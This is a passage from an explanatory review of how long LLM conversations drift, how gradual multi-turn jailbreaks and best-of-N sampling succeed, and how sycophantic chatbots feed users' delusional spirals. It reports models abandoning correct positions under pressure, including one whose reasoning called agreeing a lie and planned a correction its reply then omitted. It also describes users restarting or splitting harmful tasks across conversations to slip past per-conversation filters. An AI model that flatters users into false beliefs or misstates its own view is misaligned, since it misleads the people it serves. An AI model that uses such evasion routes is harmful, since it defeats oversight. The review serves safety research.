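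That threshold is too low, because the score can never fall below 1. The numerator always equals the model's own spread plus the average squared distance of the other model's replies from the first model's centre. Suppose two models' replies fall on the same points, 0 and 2 on a line. The average squared distance between the two sets is 2 and the spread of each is 1, so identical regions score 2. Four of the eight models score less than that. Their regions may still be distinct, since two broad clouds in 384 dimensions can have nearby centres without mixing, but the score is not evidence that they are. The evidence for a distinct region is much better for Gemini Flash.

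An attractor should also draw different conversations together. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics shrank for three models, by 40% for Gemini Flash, but grew for the other five. The debates from each of those five may have become more typical of that model, but they did not converge on one way of ending.

When two different models debated, they usually moved closer together, and one often moved more than the other. Ko and Geiping measure this influence on a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it does with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it reaches its partner's usual end point. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. The scale somewhat overstates the influence, because a model's final reply to its own copy is used to calculate both how far the model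 moved and how far away its partner's end point was. Chance variation in that reply gives a positive score on average even if the partner has no influence. Still, the changes in habits suggest that the influence is real, and that where a conversation settles depends on both parties. Both parties were models in all of these experiments, so the results don't show where a person and a model would end up.

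### Pushing a conversation off course

Conversations can end in similar places simply because they share an opening and a writer. A stronger test for an attractor is to push a conversation off course and see whether it returns. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did this with GPT-4o mini, which repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. At a chosen step, he inserted a passage written to fit the text, then compared the run's ending with that of a matching run without the insertion.

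Even without an insertion, 35% of the pairs ended in different regions, because the model's word choice is partly random. Inserting 400 tokens (about 300 words) raised this to roughly 67%. Without the 35% baseline, the insertion's effect would have seemed about twice as large as it was.

Whether inserted text had a lasting effect depended largely on how much text the loop kept. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original region after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. With the full history, about 50% did, and 75% to 80% did when the insertion was 1,500 tokens. The loop with the shorter history recovered more often because the inserted text dropped out of it after 10 to 15 steps, so its recovery doesn't show that the model returns to its original region on its own. Kaplanski points out that such a loop would lose a correction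 just as easily. A chatbot that rereads the whole transcript is closer to the loop with the full history, where the effect of an insertion tends to last. But his experiments involved no human users, and his regions are clusters of similar text, not levels of harm.

Another test is to apply the same push at every turn. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement within a conversation. They affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so they had not settled at an equilibrium in any ordinary sense. Since the claim stayed the same, the growing transcript and random sampling are the most likely causes of the switching.

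### Long conversations with people

Most real conversations end before slow drift could develop. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that the median conversation in the ShareChat collection had three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one for Perplexity. The averages are much higher (11.2 exchanges for Gemini, for example) because a minority of conversations are very long. At the extreme, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months.

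Tests that compare shorter with longer conversations have given mixed results. In *CoReflect* (2026), every model scored lower on completing tasks and on adapting to the user as conversations lengthened, and task completion fell further. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, found no reliable difference in overall scores between conversations of five or six turns and those of seven to eleven. However, it included only 38 of the longer conversations, and one of its measures declined within conversations.

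In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer interactions, using 57 real sessions of between 28 and 2,484 user messages in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points, they copied the context and asked a model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, so that the question could not affect the session. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. A second model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. They measured drift as the difference between the rating after the real session and the rating after meaningless filler of the same length.

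On one long session, the answers of 17 of the 23 models tested shifted by at least 0.30 points. But across all 57 sessions, tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. A shuffled session, or one from unrelated work, shifted the answers about as much as the real one. The amount of drift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context rather than its order, which again suggests that drift doesn't accumulate over a session. When the software condensed the older parts of a session into a summary, the level changed by an average of only −0.03 points across 169 such events.

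The size of this drift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues used five different models as raters, the raters disagreed even about the direction of the average shift, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed better on how the models ranked by drift. Newer models also varied widely in tests added in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. The tested models usually read sessions produced by other models, so the results do not show how far each would drift in its own session.

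Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, encountered similar measurement problems in 2,008 simulated conversations with AI companions. None of the four models reliably kept its assigned character, but a questionnaire and turn-by-turn ratings gave different results for how well each model did. Designing a controller would require knowing which of these measures, if any, tracks harm.

Ding and colleagues also tested a reminder, a short exchange of about 78 tokens that restated what the assistant is and showed the expected form of answer. It brought nearly all the models close to the top of the scale, and its effect did not fade measurably over the stretches they tested. Just restating the instructions worked equally well on the same questions. A reminder may therefore act as a general reset and need not correct the particular way a model has drifted.

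### When a steady level is unsafe

These measures of drift don't measure harm. KL divergence is the distance from GPT-4.1, so a harmless reply can score high because its style is unusual, while a dangerous one scores low if GPT-4.1 would also have written it. "Take a bowl", in the popcorn conversation, would probably score low. The quality of replies can also be steady but poor. In the customer-service test of Dongre and colleagues, another model rated how well the replies matched the customer's profile and goal. Without reminders, the ratings averaged 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 and stayed level or improved only mildly over the conversation.

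Noise can carry a system across a boundary even when its equilibrium is on the safe side, so a safe equilibrium does not make the safe set forward invariant. Suppose that harm occurs whenever D exceeds 20, and that D is drawn independently each turn from a normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4. D then exceeds 20 in about 11% of turns. The chance that this happens at least once in eight turns is 59%, even though the mean stays at 15.

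A pull back to equilibrium can also undo a correction. Luthra (2026) ran a small informal test in November 2026, reported in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, in which simulated users presented delusional claims to several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. An instruction to be honest, given at turn four, made the models push back. Within a few turns of the user resuming the original line, the models were affirming the claims again, although they correctly criticised the same claims when shown them in isolation. The conversation returned to its earlier state after a push, as expected near an attractor, but that state was harmful. The user's persistence caused at least part of the return.

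## Whether gradual jailbreaks build on earlier turns

Users who fail to get forbidden content with one message often get it over several. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded on 35% of harmful goals in a single turn and 86% within five, and the paper attributes part of the rise to the erosion of the model's defences. If so, a gradual jailbreak has dynamics in the engineer's sense, because the effects of earlier turns accumulate and move the model into a state where it refuses less. A filter could then detect the model getting closer to failure.

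Alternatively, the earlier turns may have no effect, and gradual jailbreaks may work only because a longer conversation contains more attempts. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. If so, a model that has refused seven times is no more likely to comply on the next attempt than one that has refused once, and a filter can't use the earlier turns to predict a jailbreak.

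### How far repetition goes on its own

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8). The cumulative success rate rises with every turn even though the model never changes. With a 35% chance per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more than the 86% in *AutoAdv*, so erosion isn't needed to explain those figures.

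Real goals differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve. The invented cases below all start at 10%.

| | Success by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 4 | By turn 8 | Chance of failing in turn 8 after holding for seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, 10% each | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 10% |
| Repeated attempts, 20% each for half of the goals and 0% for the rest | 10% | 18% | 30% | 42% | 3% |
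| Accumulation, 10% at first and 5 points more each turn | 10% | 24% | 54% | 93% | 45% |

The last column separates the two explanations better than the totals do. If turns build on one another, a model that has held for seven turns is more likely to fail on the next turn than it was on earlier ones. If turns are only repeated attempts, the chance of failure stays constant, or falls because the easy goals succeed early, leaving the hard ones. The loss of easy goals can also hide some buildup across turns, so a falling chance of failure does not rule it out.

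The total success rate after several turns can match the formula for independent, equally likely attempts even when the rates at earlier turns do not. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) measured how often a persistent attacker obtained an essay against the scientific consensus. The attacker had succeeded 6% of the time by turn one, 22% by turn two, 26% by turn three and about 28% by turn five, though the rate stayed near zero throughout for the firmest refusals. Five independent attempts at 6% would give 27%, close to the observed total, but two would give at most 12%, well below the observed 22%. The jump at the second turn must therefore have another cause, either a change in the model's state or a better second message from the attacker.

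Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how differences in difficulty between goals affect long series of attempts. They let the chance of success vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unachieved after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many goals are almost impossible. For example, if α is 0.4 and 40% of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts, about 16% would remain unachieved after 1,000. If all goals were equally hard, only about 0.01% would. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

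Sampling many replies to the same request can produce a harmful one without any earlier turns. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model. None succeeded when the model replied once to each request. With 100 replies per request, a language model acting as judge found a harmful reply for half of the requests. A cruder judge, which only checks for typical refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes.

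Some of those replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and more attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies and read 100 of them per request, it would flag at least one for 63% of the requests. The experiment shows that one refusal is weak evidence of safety, but the 50% figure may be too high.

### Equal numbers of attempts

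One way to test whether earlier turns help an attack, or just give it more tries, is to allow the same number of attempts with and without a shared history. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-JailBench* that published comparisons often don't control the number of attempts. They ran five attacks first with up to 50 exchanges per goal, then with at most 10 and no restarts. The attack success rate, the share of tested harmful goals for which an attack obtained a harmful reply, fell from 81% to 46% for one attack on GPT-5 and hardly changed for another. A high rate may therefore reflect a long search rather than the cumulative effect of earlier turns.

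Sending the same attack in one message or over several turns changes the history while keeping the content similar. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as one message and 24.1% over several turns. But 41.7% of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked only over several turns, whereas every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 over several turns also worked as a single message. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) likewise found that the more effective format depends on the task and the model. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) made a looser comparison, using eight models that use tools. Their refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points between single exchanges and longer interactions, with four models refusing more often in the longer ones and four less often.

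Repeating a refused request within the same conversation seems to achieve little. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that repeating it with minor rewording raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points on four models, whereas conversations of similar length that were organised towards the goal raised it far more. On GPT-4o, repetition raised the rate from 12% to 18%, while two independent attempts at 12% would give 23% if all goals were equally hard. Either the remaining goals were much harder, or the refusals already in the transcript made further refusals more likely, in which case the conversation's history matters but protects the model.

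Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that gradual jailbreaks build on earlier turns. They found that removing the shared history cut failures by 25.5%, and that the same final query produced different results after altered histories. However, most of the failures remained without any history.

### The same message after different histories

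The other test keeps the final message fixed and changes only the earlier turns, so the number of attempts cannot explain a difference. Lu and colleagues' role-playing experiment showed that a first turn can affect how a model answers a harmful second one. Jordan (2026) ran a broader test in August 2026 on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reported in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*.

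Jordan used 60 questions, which language models helped to write from a human-designed template. Each asks for an opinion that singles out one institution for criticism. Each model received every question ten times under each of four conditions: with no history, after a larger version of the same request, after a harmless factual question, and after an unrelated request of a kind that it usually refuses. The models nearly always declined the larger version too. Two other models judged whether the final reply complied.

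Earlier turns changed compliance substantially, but the direction varied by model. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when asked directly and 65.8% after the larger request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The unrelated request raised compliance by 16.8 percentage points in Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the harmless factual question lowered compliance in all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 points.

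Repetition alone can't explain these results for this kind of question, because the models received the same final message and had the same number of chances to answer it. The results also rule out a simple form of accumulation in which every extra turn weakens refusal. A designer who modelled the dynamics on Opus 5 would wrongly predict the direction in which extra turns shift refusal in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

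However, the questions were not dangerous. Jordan also tested requests from public test sets that the models sometimes refused. Most were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Making a larger request first did not significantly raise compliance with these requests in any of the six models, and it lowered compliance by 13.3 points in Opus 5.

Even when earlier messages help an attacker, the attacker may not need all of them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that on average about half of the earlier messages were enough to recover the same progress in a new conversation. The true share may be somewhat higher, because they looked for the shortest sequence that worked and each replay gave the model another chance to fail. The remaining messages may still have helped the attacker learn what to ask. In that case, the attack builds on them through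 the attacker's knowledge, and they may not have changed the model's state.

### Scores for every turn

If a conversation gradually weakens a model's refusals, its replies should become more compliant before it fails. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) looked for this pattern by scoring every reply. An attacking model pursued five harmful goals against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It had one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal with each model, for a total of 15 conversations. The same three models judged each reply on a scale from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help). An attack succeeded, and the conversation stopped, once at least two judges gave a reply a 4 or a 5.

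Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. The other 11 ran for all ten rounds, with scores that varied at first and settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley found no gradual erosion in these conversations and suggests that the models may have detected the persistent attack and refused more firmly.

Each conversation ended once an attack succeeded, so the late rounds come only from models that had resisted so far, and conversations in which the model resisted throughout contain no successful score by definition. It is more informative that the attacker made at least 85 further attempts after the second round and none succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, that many failures in a row would occur about once in 8,000 times. The results therefore fit repeated attempts with equal chances of success as poorly as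 they fit steady erosion of the models' resistance. They fit better if the remaining goals were much harder, or if each refusal made the next more likely.

The attacker was also weak. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and in earlier trials of up to 30 turns it stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 and began thanking the other model for its insights. Shorter conversations and a firmer instruction reduced the problem, but the attacker still declined to attack in 3 of its 41 rounds against Gemini. A more capable attacker might have gradually gotten the models to comply. There was also only one conversation for each pairing of goal and model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated.

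In the second round's one successful attack, GPT-5.2 refused at first, then complied when the attacker presented the request differently. It is hard to tell from a single conversation whether the first exchange changed the model's state or the second message would have worked just as well on its own. Sending the second message repeatedly in new conversations would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

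All three judges agreed on the four successes. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which depends on whether the model acknowledged the topic or offered an alternative while declining. The evidence that refusals hardened rests on these small differences, so it is less reliable than the evidence that refusals did not collapse. In several other rounds, one judge alone would have given a different verdict on whether the attack succeeded. Each model also judged its own replies, and the sample was too small to show whether this biased the scores.

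Switching to a different kind of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Across three models, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one attack with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a language model as the judge. Of the 50 replies they checked, 31 only restated the request.

The judges in *ADVERSA* saw only the latest reply, so they could not detect harm that accumulated across several individually acceptable replies. Newer models have since replaced the three that Owiredu-Ashley tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That finding covers the model together with its safeguards and does not show whether attacks build on earlier turns.

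### Restarts and tasks split across conversations

A filter that monitors one conversation covers only part of the system, because the user can leave and open another. The new transcript lacks any earlier refusals that had made the model more cautious, but the user remembers what they learned. Ending a suspicious conversation is therefore a weaker fallback than full braking is for a car, since the driver can't put the stopped car back at 60 metres from the wall and try again.

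Restarts also mean that a limit on the risk per conversation does not limit the risk per user. If a filter keeps the chance of harm in any one conversation to 1%, then by the formula for repeated attempts, a user who opens 90 conversations has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower if some goals were almost impossible.

A user can also split a task across conversations so that none contains all of it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues divide harmful aims into those visible in one message, those visible only in a whole conversation, and those visible only across several conversations. If the user collects harmless-looking parts from separate conversations and combines them elsewhere, each conversation may be safe by any measure a filter can compute from it. The researchers base this argument on published attacks and did not test it themselves.

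The same gap affects people who mean no harm. If the child in the popcorn example mentions being home alone in one conversation and asks for the recipe in another, a filter that reads only the second has no evidence that the cook is a child. A provider could enlarge the state by linking all conversations from one account, but it would then have to keep and compare what people wrote on different occasions. It would still miss a user who splits a task between two accounts or between two companies' models.

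## Sycophancy as feedback between user and model

In sycophantic escalation, the conversation changes what the user believes, which in turn changes the conversation. Engineers call this kind of loop positive feedback. It also occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, and a faint sound gets louder on each pass until it becomes a howl. Someone trying to jailbreak a model, by contrast, usually knows what they want before typing the first message.

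Sycophancy fits the dynamical picture better than drift or gradual jailbreaks do, because the user's belief carries over from turn to turn. Each turn changes the belief from its previous value, whereas the model's position on the Assistant Axis depended largely on the latest message. The user also takes the belief into the next conversation.

### A worked example

The following example is a simplified illustration, not a measurement. A user wants to know which of two answers is true. If they give an answer probability p, its log-odds are

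ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up.

Suppose an honest reply points to the true answer 60% of the time. A user who knows this should shift their log-odds by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 toward the answer each reply supports. One reply takes an undecided user from 50% to 60% confidence in that answer, and a second reply supporting the same answer takes them to 69%.

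Now let a share π of the replies simply agree with the user, who goes on treating every reply as honest. If the user leans towards the false answer and says so, each agreeing reply moves them 0.405 further towards it. Honest replies pull them back, but only by 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081 on average, since 60% of them point to the truth and 40% away from it. The mean push towards the false answer is therefore

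0.405 × (π − 0.2(1 − π)) = 0.405 × (1.2π − 0.2)

per turn, which is zero when π is 1/6. Below that share, the user drifts back towards the truth on average. Above it, they move further away. At π = 0.8 the mean push is about 0.31 per turn, enough to take someone from barely leaning towards the false answer to 99% certainty in roughly 15 turns.

Nobody in this example intends the outcome. The model just agrees with the latest message, and the user's only reasoning error is treating that agreement as evidence.

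### The spiral in an ideal reasoner

The numbers come from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, February 2026), which simulates a user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In each round the user states one of the two answers, with a probability equal to their confidence in it (70% of the time if they are 70% sure). The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.

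For each of eleven values of π, Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds, with the user starting out 50% sure of each answer. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer. This was very rare with a chatbot that was always honest, because it takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. The probability of that is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of the users became certain of the false answer and half of the true one, depending on what they said early on.

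Between these extremes, beliefs also split. At π = 0.8, some simulated users quickly became sure of the truth and others just as sure of the falsehood. By direct calculation from the same assumptions, roughly 30% of users eventually become certain of the falsehood at π = 0.5 and 44% at π = 0.8. Even at π = 0.1, where replies still push users towards the truth on average, spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot, because agreement makes it harder to recover from an unlucky run of misleading replies.

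Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, whatever the user had said, to separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood alone. This chatbot misled some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every value of π above zero, and the difference is the effect of the feedback.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements is only a partial remedy, because it can still choose which truths to state. When the user voices the false answer, there is a 1 − 0.6² = 64% probability that at least one of the two facts supports it, and a flattering chatbot reports a supporting fact. In the worked example, the restriction raises the tipping point from 1/6 to 5/12. The table shows the mean push per turn towards the false answer, in log-odds, for a user who voices that answer.

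| Share of flattering replies (π) | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot picks from two true facts | Chatbot picks from ten true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1/6 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5/12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

In the simulations, which used two facts per round, banning the chatbot from inventing facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. The last column suggests that this result overstates how much the ban helps. With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot almost always finds one that supports the user, so the ban makes little difference, and most disputed questions about health or politics involve far more than ten facts.

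The other remedy they tested was warning users. An informed user knows the chatbot may flatter but not how often, and estimates that rate, π, along with the answer. Spirals became much rarer, though their rate stayed significantly above the honest baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Heavier flattery misled fewer users because it was easier to spot. Selected truths were more effective than invented claims at misleading informed users, probably because they are harder to detect statistically.

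The remaining risk is small in absolute terms. A reasoner whose assumptions are correct is seldom 99% sure of something false, and for this informed user the rate of such errors, averaged over all values of π, cannot exceed 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users also discount flattery less reliably than the ideal user does. In two widely reported cases, users began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

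A related theory from June 2026 treats belief as moving continuously. In the simplest case considered by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, the log-odds x change at the rate

dx/dt = ax − 2r sinh x.

Here r measures how readily the user returns to an open mind when left alone, and a is the strength of the feedback, which is the assistant's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. When a is below 2r, the user settles at even odds. Above 2r, even odds become unstable and two stable beliefs appear, one on each side. With r = 0.5 and a = 2.5, the user ends up about 93% certain of one side or the other. Ghosh and colleagues measured neither a nor r in anyone, and the tipping point follows from the equation they chose, so the model illustrates how a user could get stuck in a belief but isn't evidence that people do.

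### What the chat logs of affected users show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, from March 2026, provides the most detailed evidence from real conversations. It analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people, found through a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists who had covered such cases. The study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

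After reading samples of the logs, the team defined 28 codes, such as the user endorsing a delusion or the chatbot implying that it is sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. On 560 test messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The raters also disagreed with one another fairly often, so the percentages are approximate.

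By this count, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the sort that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in all but one of the logs. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

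The study's overall sycophancy figure is less useful because it is inconsistent (more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another) and includes summaries of what the user just said, which are also a normal part of good listening.

These numbers can't be used to estimate how common spirals are, because the researchers chose the participants on the basis that something had gone wrong. There is also no comparison group, so chatbots may call the ideas of untroubled users momentous just as often. The logs can't establish a cause either. Someone developing a delusion for other reasons would also write grandiose messages, and an agreeable chatbot would echo them. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already attached may both write them and stay longer.

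*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, April 2026) used logs from 19 people in the same project to estimate how users and chatbots influence each other. In its statistical model, each delusional message adds to a total influence on later messages, and that total decays over time. The model allows each party to influence the other's later messages and its own. Including the influence of chatbots on users improved the fit by far more than chance would explain, although it raised the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by only about 1%.

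A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone before the next reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker, with a half-life of 0.8 user messages. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 replies, and was also the largest once repeated messages had added up. On average, it raised the log-odds of another delusional reply by 1.09, which roughly triples the odds, compared with an average of 0.38 for the chatbot's effect on users. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone sets it in motion. If they are right, much of the feedback comes through the transcript and doesn't need the user to reinforce it each time.

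Their evidence shows which kinds of messages tend to follow others, but a subject that both parties keep returning to would produce much the same pattern. The labelling may add to this pattern, because the annotating model saw the three preceding messages and a delusional message could have made the next one look delusional. The labels also describe what users wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

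Company data cover far more people but include less detail about each person. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These conditions existed long before chatbots, so the figure doesn't show how many cases a chatbot caused or worsened.

### How readily models give way

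A model's tendency to agree is the part of the loop that researchers can measure without risk to vulnerable people, by having a simulated user press the model. A 2025 test called SYCON Bench did this over five turns, and *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) extended it to 25 turns. In *SPINE*, the simulated user holds a false belief or a stereotype, answers each reply with a new argument, and never changes its mind. The paper counts a model as having collapsed when it asserts the user's claim as a general truth.

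On 100 questions that rested on a false belief, the collapse rate rose between turn 5 and turn 25 from 25% to 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 42% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 50% to 92% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 51% to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models resisted stereotypes better, with collapse rates of 20% to 62% by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, but that no comparable training teaches them to stand by facts.

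As with jailbreaks, a rising total of collapses doesn't prove that pressure accumulates. On questions it initially answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra's risk of collapsing was about 6% per turn up to turn 10 and about 3% afterwards. Repeated attempts on questions of unequal difficulty would produce this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro's risk rose from about 15% per turn in turns 2 to 5 to 32% in turns 6 to 10. Its resistance may have weakened, or the simulated user's later arguments may have been better. A monitor would have had little warning in either model's case, because drops in the firmness of a model's replies did not reliably predict a collapse.

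Four of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 50% to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and type of question, that reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors respond to metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out.

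*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), also published in September 2026, used gentler and more varied pressure over five user messages and five replies. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, behaved sycophantically in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a test model behave sycophantically, kept that one. They report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply and conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. But even if failures were spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would come after the first, and the most common failure, abandoning a position under pressure, cannot happen in a first reply.

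These tests give only a rough idea of π. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 test called SycEval, but Pulipaka and colleagues point out that SycEval counts every changed answer as sycophantic, even a justified one. π appears to be much lower in ordinary conversations. Anthropic studied 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of them contained sycophantic behaviour. If the other 91% contained none, the average share of sycophantic replies per conversation is at most 9%, below the tipping point of 1/6. But the rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for conversations about spirituality, so someone who returns to such a subject every day may face a much higher π than the average user.

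Tests that use simulated users who cannot be persuaded also miss the model's effect on the user, which is half of the feedback loop. SPINE measures how users influence models, but its simulated users have no beliefs for the model to change.

Even a model that rarely starts to flatter may continue once it has begun. Anthropic tested this by giving newer models real conversations with older versions of Claude, some of them possibly sycophantic, and having them write the next reply. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select only conversations that needed correcting, so the true recovery rates may be higher. It explains that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which agrees with the strong self-influence in Mehta and colleagues' analysis.

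OpenAI described a similar weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. By October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains and introduced short safety notes that carry over between conversations. That work covers suicide, self-harm and violence, not the gradual growth of false beliefs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of more than 1,000 turns, found that ChatGPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to reinforce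 delusions but was still sycophantic and seldom pushed back.

### When part of the state is a person

The user's belief is part of the state, but a controller can only infer it from the user's messages, and Jin and colleagues showed how much users leave out of them.

The usual ways of modelling the other party don't fit a user in a spiral. Bajcsy and Fisac's worst-case assumption makes sense against an attacker, but this user isn't trying to defeat anything. They may be frightened or elated, and they believe what they write. A filter that treats them as an opponent may produce a suspicious reply or a refusal when they most need a patient answer.

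Steering a user's belief toward a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed, can mislead the user even when the target is true. In the worked example, an honest assistant needs about 60 turns on average to make an undecided user 99% sure of the truth, while one that mentions only the facts in favour of the truth needs 12. The second assistant would be using the truth-only flatterer's technique, and the user would end up right but misled about the strength of the evidence. If the designer had picked the wrong answer, the same controller would spread the error just as efficiently. On many subjects, no designer is entitled to pick an answer. Spirituality, which had the highest rate of sycophancy in Anthropic's data, is one of them, because it has no authoritative set of correct answers.

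A controller cannot simply resist growing certainty either, because a user who is learning something true also becomes more certain over the conversation and may be right to reject the model's first answer.

Reducing π is a more defensible aim. It constrains the model's conduct and weakens the feedback without requiring anyone to decide what the user should believe, since the example's tipping point of 1/6 is the same whichever answer is true. OpenAI's rule that its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress is partly a constraint of this kind, though someone still has to judge which beliefs are ungrounded.

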